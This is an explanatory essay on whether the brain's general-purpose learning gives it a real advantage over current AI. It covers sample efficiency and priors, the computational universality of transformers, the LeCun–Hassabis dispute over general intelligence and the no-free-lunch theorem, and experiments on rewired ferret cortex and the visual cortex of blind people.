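# Is the brain's general-purpose computing a real advantage over current AI, and how is the comparison made?

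## What "general-purpose" means and what a fair comparison needs

Many people who compare the human brain with current AI conclude that the brain is more general-purpose, meaning that it can take on many different tasks without anyone redesigning it. The usual argument is that one brain learns to speak, play chess and drive, each from a modest amount of experience, while an AI system needs vast amounts of data for each. The interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel made this case in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). He estimates that the leading language models train on close to a million times as many words as a person meets before adulthood, and that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. A person can also learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not yet enabled robots to do complex,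 open-ended work alone. Lappin (2026) makes a milder claim in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concluding from recent research that language models often perform impressively with language but are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising on reasoning tasks.

The claim matters outside biology because some forecasts of general AI depend on it. General AI here means a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the mental work people do.

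### How a brain and a language model learn

A brain contains tens of billions of neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses called spikes to one another. Neurons connect at synapses, and learning can change the strength of these connections. A spike can make the next neuron more or less likely to fire, and a stronger synapse makes this effect larger. Neuroscientists think that a brain stores much of what it learns in these strengths and in the pattern of connections. When someone hears a question, neurons in the ear fire, activity spreads through the brain, and muscles in the throat and mouth produce the reply. The brain keeps learning throughout this process, so it has changed slightly by the time the person has answered.

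Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer. An architecture is the fixed plan of a system's units and connections. It is distinct from what the system has learned and from its learning rule, the procedure that adjusts the system with experience. A trained model stores what it has learned in its parameters, adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, which is why people often compare a parameter to a synapse. The model takes in text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next.

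Training begins with pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict a large body of data. A program runs through the text, checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adds up a penalty:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

θ stands for all the parameters, x_t for the token at position t, and x_{<t} for the tokens before it. The actual next token adds 0.69 to the penalty if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, developers reward the model for good answers. After that, they usually freeze the parameters and release the model.

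The model answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to the text and using the longer text to pick the next. It can still learn a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but this doesn't change its parameters.

*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) finds little in the transformer that resembles a brain beyond simplified neurons and activity passing along connections. The transformer has no spikes, no variety of synapse types and no areas specialised for language in the way the brain's are. These differences don't settle which system is more general, because that depends on what "general" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

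### Three senses of "general-purpose"

Computer scientists often use "general-purpose" to mean universal, or able in principle to compute anything computable. They define this using the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine and, according to the Church–Turing thesis, can compute anything computable.

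Language models already meet this standard. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) treats a model's text as a queue. The model reads a stretch at the front, writes one or two symbols at the back, moves forward by one symbol and repeats. Schuurmans and his colleagues translated a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules of the form "on reading these symbols, write those", and wrote a single prompt under which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. They did not change the model's parameters, and they switched off the randomness in its choices.

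The result assumes that the text can grow without limit and that the model is run in an unusual way, since output normally continues the stretch of text the model has just read. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), known results tend to limit a transformer that must answer at once to TC⁰, roughly the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, while a transformer that can write unlimited intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine. A brain also needs unlimited external storage, because its own memory is finite. With a rulebook and endless paper, a patient person could carry out the same 2,027 rules, so universality gives neither side an advantage.

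Universality also has little to do with learning. An ordinary desktop computer with unlimited memory would be universal, but it would learn nothing until someone wrote a learning program for it. Theorists know much less about what transformers can learn than about what they can compute, and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that much of the literature has studied computation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also distinguishes what an architecture can represent from what a model of finite size achieves, and places practical transformers far below the theoretical limit.

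The second sense, breadth of learning, is the ability to learn many things from experience. Admirers of the brain usually mean this when they call it general-purpose. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company SSI, described it in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He said that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies instead on continual learning, which means adding lasting skills during use. He pictured a future AI as an eager and brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows very little and can go on to become a programmer or a doctor.

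That teenager would score badly on breadth of performance, the ability to do well across many tasks now. Current language models have a great deal of this. A developer can give a system high performance without giving it the ability to learn. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) describes a program that stores a huge number of situations with a good response to each, and handles any new situation by reusing the response to the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a program can master any video game, yet it barely generalises. Skill at chess misleads people for a related reason. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for much else, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with methods that were useful for little besides chess.

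A more efficient learner does not necessarily perform better. Patel himself points out that an AI company can afford extremely wasteful training because it trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. With enough data, a model that learns slowly may become better at more jobs than a person, who learns faster but has only one lifetime to learn.

### Sample efficiency and priors

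The usual measure of learning ability is sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The definition has to specify the level because a learner that needs ten examples to become mediocre may need ten million to become excellent.

Sample efficiency depends heavily on priors, which are whatever a learner brings to a task before its first example, whether from evolution, earlier experience, design or training. The blog essay *The Trap of the Three Buckets* (2026) gives the example of a child who sees one dog and then recognises others. The child has already spent years learning about objects, faces, movement, animals and what adults mean when they point, and connects the word "dog" to that knowledge.

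Counting earlier learning can change the ratio a great deal, as an invented example shows. A woman and a program both learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones in photographs, and both must get 95 out of 100 right. She needs 20 labelled photographs and the program needs 20,000, so she looks 1,000 times as efficient. But if 9,980 things she had seen earlier in life also taught her something useful for the task, and the program started blank, her total is 10,000 against 20,000 and the ratio falls to 2. If engineers had also trained the program on 980,000 other photographs beforehand, its total is 1,000,000 against her 10,000, and the ratio rises to 100.

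All three ratios are correct. The figure of 1,000 tells an employer what it costs to add this one skill today, and the other two compare whole histories of learning. The soft spot is the 9,980, because nobody knows how to count the useful part of a person's past. Chollet's formula for intelligence has the same difficulty built into it. In outline, each task contributes

$$\text{expected value of}\;\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

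where "generalisation" stands for how far the task departs from what the learner and its developers could have prepared for. Chollet concedes that measuring priors in full is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar.

Evolution is the most disputed prior. If billions of years of natural selection amount to the brain's pretraining, it seems unfair to count only the data of one lifetime. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters fill terabytes, so the genome cannot contain a trained network. He thinks evolution more likely produced good settings and goals for learning. The genome is too small to list synapse strengths one by one, but it could still encode a few assumptions that help a great deal. An assumption such as "things go on existing when out of sight" takes little space to store and greatly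 reduces the data needed for learning.

In his conversation with Patel, Sutskever granted that evolution may explain why people see and move so well. But he argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so people who learn them quickly may simply have a better way of learning. This argument has force, but it assumes that mathematics draws little on much older abilities with space, quantity and language.

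### Five questions for any comparison

Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison are a shared range of tasks, a fixed level of skill and similar priors. Any comparison between brains and machines should also account for the units of measurement and the resources used in computing.

1. Is the task the same? OpenAI's program Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2, but Chollet points out that it played a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

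2. Are the priors comparable? A person who learns to steer a robot arm in an afternoon has been handling objects since infancy and has only the controls to learn. A program that starts without that history must learn about objects too.

3. Is data counted in the same unit? By Patel's estimate a childhood contains some 200 million tokens of language, but tens or hundreds of billions if sight and the other senses count. Practice raises the same difficulty. A student may work a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in training may attempt it a thousand times, and one can book that as a single example or as a thousand.

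4. Is computation counted? A learner can often save data by computing more over the data it has. Energy is a rough stand-in, and an easy one to get wrong. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* sets the gigawatt-hours of a training run against a brain's use of less than one kilowatt-hour a day and arrives at a factor of a million. That divides a total by a daily rate. Over eighteen years a brain at one kilowatt-hour a day would use about 6,600, and a training run of 10 gigawatt-hours would then use about 1,500 times as much.

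5. Is the standard of performance the same? "Human level" may mean an expert, an average volunteer or the best of a crowd. *H-ARC* (2024) measured people on ARC, Chollet's collection of coloured-grid puzzles, and warns that its averages describe paid internet workers at a given rate of pay, and might shift with other incentives, more time pressure or a broader sample. The number of tries matters as well: *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) scored people and models on their first attempt only, where other ARC evaluations allow two or three.

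A test's answer key can be wrong. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found a remark that the key to a test of social supportiveness marked "unsupportive". Most people had rated the remark in the upper half of the scale, so a model that agreed with them would have lost the point.

### Competence and performance

A test score measures behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to ability. Psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish competence, what a system knows or is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to AI, drawing on research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall. Yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that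 they do know and drop toys only because their hands are clumsy. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that a difference in competence is real. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

Firestone describes three ways to remove such obstacles between people and machines: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or fit the task to each. He and a colleague, Zhou, tried the second with abstract patterns that image-recognition networks confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". Without prompting, people see only stripes and swirls, but when they had to choose from the network's list of labels, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Some differences remained after such checks. Kim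 and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance on a problem that people find trivial. Firestone could find no unequal condition to explain this, and he considered the difference deep. His conclusion concerns the image networks of that period, not today's language models.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes the clearest case of an unequal test for language models. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Time to compute can matter as much, since the same model may fail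 a problem when it must answer at once but solve it when it can write out a longer chain of reasoning.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers tend to use the distinction to discount a model's successes and seldom to excuse its failures. Excusing failures has its own danger, because a determined defender can find an excuse for any of them. Lampinen's case was convincing because he named the obstacle, removed it and got a different result.

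Other comparisons are still disputed. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched average human performance on analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's group answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter, and that counting isn't part of analogy. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people also have to keep count in the shuffled alphabet, but this may be easier for them, especially when they can look back at the letters. We can't tell from the scores alone whether counting belongs to the task, so we can't tell whether the models lack the ability to draw analogies or only the means to show it.

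## The dispute over whether human intelligence is general at all

Comparisons between people and machines usually assume that people are general learners. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected this in December 2025 on The Information Bottleneck podcast (*EP20*, 2025), saying that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both men.

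Universal intelligence has a formal definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the system, μ ranges over all computable environments, and V is the system's expected reward in each. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. Hassabis made a weaker claim for the brain. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns. But in theory, he wrote, the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He counted the human brain and AI foundation models (large models, such as language models, trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) as "approximate Turing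 Machines".

LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), where they deny that people are general in either sense.

### Turing machines, brains and paper

A Turing machine has a tape of cells that hold one symbol each, a head that sits over one cell, a current state, and a finite table of rules. At each step the machine finds the rule for its state and the symbol under the head. It then writes the symbol that the rule prescribes, moves one cell left or right, and takes on a new state. Three rules are enough to add one to any binary number, if the head starts on the last digit:

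| State | Symbol under the head | Write | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | move left, stay in "carry" |
| carry | 0 | 1 | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | stop |

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine turns the last two 1s into 0s, turns the 0 before them into a 1, and stops at 1100, which is twelve. The same rules work on a number with a billion digits, because the tape supplies all the memory. A universal machine treats another machine's table as data. Someone writes that table on the tape next to that machine's input, and the universal machine repeatedly looks up the relevant rule and carries it out. A universal machine's own table can be tiny. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found one with 15 states and two symbols, so it has at most 30 rules.

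A brain on its own is not a Turing machine, because it has a finite number of distinguishable states. Suppose a listener hears a run of opening brackets and must judge whether the same number of closing brackets follows. If the listener's brain has S possible states, then after more than S opening brackets it must have been in the same state at two different counts. It will give the same answer for both counts when the same closing brackets follow, so it will get one of them wrong. Every finite memory has such a limit, although S is astronomically large and any real listener would lose count much sooner.

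Paper removes the limit, as it did for the patient person with the 2,027 rules. The pages serve as the tape, and a finger on the rulebook can mark the current state, so the person doesn't have to remember it. With Neary and Woods's machine, 30 rules are enough for any computation. But this ability comes mostly from the paper. Following the rules takes so little intelligence that being able to do it can hardly be what makes the brain special.

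Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that the brain is even approximately universal, and argue that even if it were, limits on memory, time and attention would restrict it to a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their doubt is weak when applied to a person who can write things down on paper. They are right about the limits, but current AI has the same kind of limits.

### What a transformer can compute

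A transformer chooses each token in a single pass through its layers, called a forward pass. A longer text gives each layer more work to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations the model can perform one after another in that pass stays almost the same, however long the problem is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They allowed texts of any length n, but assumed that the precision of the model's numbers is proportional to log n, which for a million tokens is some fixed multiple of 20 bits. Under that assumption, circuits of fixed depth can reproduce anything the transformer does in one pass, which is why one pass is limited to TC⁰.

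Tracking shuffled cups illustrates the limit. Someone puts five cups in a row, reads out a long list of swaps, and asks where each cup ended up. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that fixed-depth circuits cannot solve this for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do so in a single pass either, however well it is trained, though it may still handle every list up to some length.

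The difficulty goes away when the model can write down the position of the cups after each swap. Every new token starts another forward pass, so each pass has to handle only one swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how the benefit depends on the number of written steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve every problem that a finite-state machine can, including the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal again assumed logarithmic precision, this time in the combined length of the input and the written steps. They also idealised attention, the operation with which a transformer looks up earlier tokens,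 and slightly changed how each layer rescales its input.

Full universality requires that the number of steps have no limit. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic proved universality for this case in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021), assuming numbers of unlimited precision and an attention operation that picks the best match instead of blending many. No computer chip provides unlimited precision. Schuurmans avoided that assumption in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) by connecting an existing Google model to an external memory, with a simple program handling the reading and writing. The model could then stay finite, as the person with the rulebook does.

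Brains and transformers are both finite on their own, and both become universal when someone adds unlimited storage. A transformer is finite because a real model has fixed precision and a maximum length of text. People also depend on intermediate steps. Few could glance at a list of 200 cup swaps and name the final order, but many could work it out with a pencil.

These proofs assume that the machine never makes an error, which is a large assumption for either side. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a language model's errors compound as its output grows. They cite LeCun's formula, in which an answer of n steps, with a chance e of error at each, is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance of error per step, a 1,000-step answer is correct about 37% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. The same formula would apply to a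 clerk following a rulebook, but clerks can correct errors by checking their work, and so can a model.

### Why universality does not give the power to learn

Hassabis's claim was about learning, which universality alone doesn't provide, as the example of the desktop computer showed.

Taken literally, what he describes is impossible for any computer, even one with a learning program installed. For any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and always predicts the next digit, we can build a string that it gets entirely wrong by running the program and writing down the opposite of each prediction. The string is computable, since the program itself helps to generate it, yet the program will mispredict every digit however much time, memory and data it has. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against the idea of a perfect method of inductive reasoning. If a brain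 is roughly a Turing machine, there is also a string whose every digit it would mispredict.

This does little to weaken a more modest version of the claim. The string is designed to be hard for one particular learner, and another learner might find it easy. Hassabis could say that brains and foundation models can learn an enormous range of things, and he would probably be right. But he can't use the theory of computation to determine how wide that range is, or whether it is wider for brains.

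### LeCun's count of the optic nerve

LeCun supports his side with a counting argument from an earlier interview, the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun treats each fibre as either on or off, and asks how many yes-or-no visual tasks, such as telling whether a face is in view, there could be and how many of them a brain could do.

With three fibres there are 2³ = 8 patterns of on and off. A task assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tasks. A million fibres give

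$$2^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{301{,}030} \text{ patterns, and so about } 2^{10^{301{,}030}} \text{ tasks.}$$

(The interview transcript also gives the number of tasks as two to the one million, but that is only the number of patterns.) A brain's capacity is much smaller than the number of possible tasks. A generous estimate is 10¹⁵ synapses holding 100 bits each, so the wiring contains 10¹⁷ bits and can take at most 2^(10¹⁷) different forms. Even if each form performed a different task, together they would cover a vanishingly small fraction of the possible tasks. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

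The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to every physical machine. A memory needs 2ᵏ bits to store any possible task over k fibres, one bit for each pattern. The imagined brain could manage 56 fibres, and a language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters could manage 43. A memory with one bit for every atom in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰ of them, would reach 265, far short of a million. Everything is specialised by this test, so the word no longer separates a person from a chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues might accept this, since they call universal generality a myth in practical terms. But the argument gives no reason to think that people are narrower than AI.

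Nearly all the tasks in the count are also worthless. They assign yes and no to patterns at random, so there is no rule to discover and the answers can only be memorised. LeCun is aware of this, and compares these tasks to the heat in a gas, where we know the pressure and temperature but not the motion of each molecule. He suspects that some of what we ignore may have structure that we are not wired to perceive. That is possible, and a useful task of that kind would be much better evidence of human specialisation than the count is. *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports that LeCun told an audience at Columbia that the problems we can imagine are just the problems we can imagine. This implies that we may have blind spots, but doesn't show how large or important they are.

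LeCun's other argument in the interview is stronger because it concerns learning. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and inserted a device that scrambled the fibres, always in the same way. The signal would carry as much information as before. But LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to near neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the scene would now arrive far apart. The wiring contains a prior that things close together in the world are related.

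This is a thought experiment, but the effect of scrambling pixels is clear in artificial networks. If every input connects to every unit of the next layer, and the connections start with random strengths, scrambling the pixels makes no difference to how well the network learns on average. Such a network is more general than the visual cortex in this one respect, but it needs more data because it has to learn from examples which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks look for patterns in small patches of a picture, so they have a built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related. This helps them learn ordinary images from less data but makes them do worse on scrambled ones.

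### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both men appeal to a theorem about this trade, which the three fibres and their 256 tasks can illustrate. Say a learner is given the right answers for seven of the eight patterns and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 tasks fit those seven answers, one with yes for the eighth pattern and one with no, so any guess is right for one task and wrong for the other. Averaged over all 256 tasks, every learner, including a brain or a transformer, gets the unseen pattern right half the time, the same as a coin toss.

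David Wolpert proved general results of this kind for learning in 1996. A year later he and William Macready proved the version for search, in which a procedure tries out points one at a time to find a good one. For any two procedures A and B that never try the same point twice,

$$\sum_{f} P(\text{values found} \mid f, A) = \sum_{f} P(\text{values found} \mid f, B)$$

where f runs over all possible problems, each with equal weight. If A beats B on some problems, B must beat A by as much on the rest.

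The theorem holds because it weights all problems equally, but that makes it a poor guide to real learners, because problems don't occur equally often in the world. Photographs are mostly smooth, objects persist, and sentences have grammar. A learner that expects such regularities can beat another learner at every task anyone cares about and lose only on random tables that neither will ever be given. The theorem therefore implies that a successful learner needs priors that suit its surroundings. It doesn't limit how many useful tasks one set of priors can serve, and a prior like "nearby things tend to be related" serves a great many. Legg and Hutter's measure also weights problems unequally, favouring simple environments.

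Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that general AI is unachievable if its definition covers literally everything computable. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. So they expect a system that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist. Their best example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which succeeded at predicting protein shapes because its design and training data were aimed at that one problem.

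The budget argument is separate from the theorem, and it assumes that tasks have nothing in common. Its proponents acknowledge that a system can gain from learning several tasks together when the tasks share structure, and can lose when they compete for the same capacity. Pretraining relies on a great many tasks sharing structure. Specialised systems will probably do better on proteins and laundry, but pretraining has worked for translating and summarising. No theorem could have shown in advance which tasks would benefit.

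### Carlsen, chess and what remains of "uniquely general"

LeCun and Hassabis also discussed chess. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves and replies. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, is not good at chess compared with computers. They say that he looks good to us only because other people are worse, and that it isn't even hard to write a program that plays much better than he does.

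This shows that human brains are badly suited to searching through moves against a clock, but people can still learn chess, as Carlsen did. A system can lose to a specialist at every task and still be general, much as a decathlete would lose most events to athletes who specialize in them. Machines can also master chess without a design specific to the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning procedure to reach a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go, though it needed a separately trained network for each. Goldfeder and his co-authors respond that even general methods succeed by exploiting strong structure in a family of tasks. That is true of AlphaZero and presumably of brains.

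Hassabis instead marvelled that people could invent chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These achievements are limited evidence about a single brain, because civilisation is the work of many people over many centuries, who used writing to preserve what each of them found out. Chess is an especially poor example because people designed it for people, so it was bound to suit the human mind.

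Science is a better example of general human intelligence, because quantum mechanics is not fitted to the abilities that hunter-gatherers evolved. It also poses a problem for the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that people adapt superbly "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". Either quantum mechanics lies outside that range and people adapt well beyond it, or the range is so wide that calling people specialised tells us very little.

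Much of the dispute is about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, which is all that most admirers of the brain mean by calling it general. They expect the objection that this is an argument about semantics, and answer that a whole field's goal deserves an accurate name. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they would measure by how quickly a system acquires new skills. People do rather well on this measure, which LeCun recommends even though he denies that human intelligence is general.

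The claim that human intelligence is uniquely general is harder to defend than the claim that it is general. Given external storage, brains and transformers are both capable of universal computation, and Hassabis himself put the two in the same class. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argue that by reasonable standards some AI systems are already generally intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, rather than a single capacity that a system has more or less of. An AI system can then be superhuman in one field and worse than a person in another, so it is possible to accept much of the commentary's argument without treating AI as a copy of the human mind.

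The brain may still be unusual in how many structured tasks it can learn, how little experience it needs for each, and how well it keeps old skills while adding new ones. The theory of computation neither rules out nor establishes an advantage in these areas. LeCun's thought experiment about a scrambled optic nerve is closer to the kind of evidence that could, because it leads to a prediction about what living tissue can and cannot learn.

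## What cortical tissue can learn: rewired ferrets, blind people and neurons in a dish

Neuroscientists have induced fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to grow into the part of the brain that normally receives signals from the ears. They wanted to know whether a brain region's function depends on its own structure or on the signals that reach it. They kept the fibres in order, whereas LeCun imagined scrambling a baby's optic nerve, which nobody has done.

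### One learning procedure or many special-purpose parts

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, a few millimetres thick. Different areas of it do different work. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, receives signals from the eyes, and the primary auditory cortex, at the side, receives signals from the ears. Under a microscope these areas look much alike, with similar kinds of neurons in about six layers. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every area performs the same basic operation, and that areas differ in function because their inputs and outputs differ. Researchers call this idea cortical uniformity, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has based a forecast of general AI partly on it.

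The universal learning hypothesis extends the idea to the whole mind. According to this hypothesis, people are born with a learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough plan of the brain's wiring and a few simple circuits, and they learn everything else, including how to recognise faces and make plans. One of its supporters' arguments is that the genome is too small to list every synapse but has room to describe one small circuit and how to repeat it.

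The rival hypothesis is evolved modularity. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools that natural selection shaped for separate problems. Supporters point out that brain areas lie in nearly the same places in everyone. Damage to one area can destroy a person's ability to recognise faces and leave the rest of their vision intact. Many mammals can also walk within hours of birth.

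None of this settles the question. A newborn foal relies largely on circuits outside the cortex to walk. Damage to a face-recognition area would cause face blindness whether the area had learned the task or evolved for it. And visual cortex may lie in the same place in everyone only because the fibres from the eyes always arrive there. A better test is to change the input an area receives. If the auditory cortex is specialised for sound, it should be poor at processing signals from the eye.

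### Sending the eye's signals to the auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain with a separate relay for each sense. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how Schneider and Frost rerouted these signals in hamsters and Mriganka Sur did so in ferrets. In the ferrets, surgeons destroyed one of the eye's usual targets in the midbrain and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory relay. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory relay, which sent visual signals on to the auditory cortex by its usual route. The surgeons operated one day after birth, before fibres from the thalamus had grown into the main layers of the cortex, and did not operate on the auditory cortex itself.

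An ordinary auditory cortex contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency. In *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues found that the rewired cortex instead contained a two-dimensional map of the visual scene. Neighbouring points in the scene activated neighbouring neurons, so the operation preserved the spatial order that LeCun's surgeon would have destroyed.

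In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) looked for a more specific sign of vision. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at one particular angle, and neurons that prefer similar angles lie close together. The preferred angle turns through its full range around points called pinwheel centres, like the spokes of a wheel. Sharma and colleagues showed striped patterns to adult ferrets, photographed cortical activity and recorded from single neurons. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were as sharply tuned to angle as those in normal visual cortex, and fired about as strongly. The same patterns produced no detectable activity in the auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets.

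The rewired map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre against 4.5 in normal visual cortex. Rewiring also changed the connections within the cortex. A tracer injected at one spot marked an average of 12 separate patches of connected cells in both rewired and visual cortex, but only 4 in ordinary auditory cortex. The patches in the rewired cortex were larger and less regular than those in visual cortex. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had a "less graceful organization". The map comparison used four rewired animals and three normal ones, but the differences between rewired and ordinary auditory cortex are large.

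Such neurons might respond to light without the animal seeing anything. Pressing on a closed eyelid makes you see flashes, and by the same reasoning, according to Georgia State University's account of the work, activity in the auditory cortex should always produce a sensation of sound. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in ferrets with only one side of the brain rewired. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) gives a simplified version of the design. The trainers taught ferrets to go left when they saw a light on their normal side and right when they heard a sound. The trainers then showed them a light on the other side, where the signal went to the auditory cortex. If the ferrets had experienced this light as a sound, they should have gone right, but they went left.

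The rewired ferrets still responded to lights after the experimenters destroyed the normal visual relay on the rewired side. When the experimenters also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to lights on that side. The rewired ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though they could not make out stripes as fine as an ordinary ferret can. Poorer signals to the auditory cortex may partly explain this, since Sharma and colleagues note that most of the rerouted fibres came from a different class of retinal cell from those that supply normal visual cortex.

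Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept these results in *Against cortical reorganisation* but draw a narrower conclusion. They point out that an animal can detect a light without neurons tuned to angles, so the behaviour doesn't show that the new map was useful. Frost's group came closer to testing this in rewired hamsters. The hamsters learned to distinguish patterns by the angle of their stripes, and lost the ability when the experimenters destroyed their auditory cortex.

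Makin and Krakauer also argue that the auditory cortex did not acquire a new kind of computation. The primary auditory and visual areas have similar circuits, so the auditory cortex may have applied its usual operation to a new input, as Sur's group had suggested. But this is close to Mountcastle's proposal that cortical areas perform the same operation to begin with. Either way, the ferret experiments support uniformity between two sensory areas. They don't show that the whole cortex is uniform, because nobody has sent the eye's signals to the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and has a different structure. Nobody measured how much visual experience the auditory cortex needed either, so the experiments are evidence about how widely cortex can learn, not about its sample efficiency.

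### The visual cortex of people born blind

More than a third of the primate cortex is associated with vision (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*). In people born blind, this area receives no signals from working eyes, yet brain scans show activity there when they read Braille, listen to speech or do arithmetic.

Some of the areas seem to keep their usual function but use another sense. An area that responds to moving objects in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Another, which responds to pictures of bodies, becomes active when a blind person recognises a hand shape by touch. These findings are consistent with the idea that brain areas specialise more in a task, such as detecting motion, than in a sense.

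The results on language and mathematics are more surprising, because grammar has little in common with seeing. Xiao and colleagues describe studies in which the visual cortex of people born blind responded more strongly to sentences with more complex grammar, and those with stronger responses did better on the grammatical task. Activity in this area also varied with the difficulty of mathematical problems. Similar language tasks do not activate the visual cortex of sighted people. Some researchers conclude that cortex is "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that one area can take on many unrelated mental functions, depending on the signals it receives.

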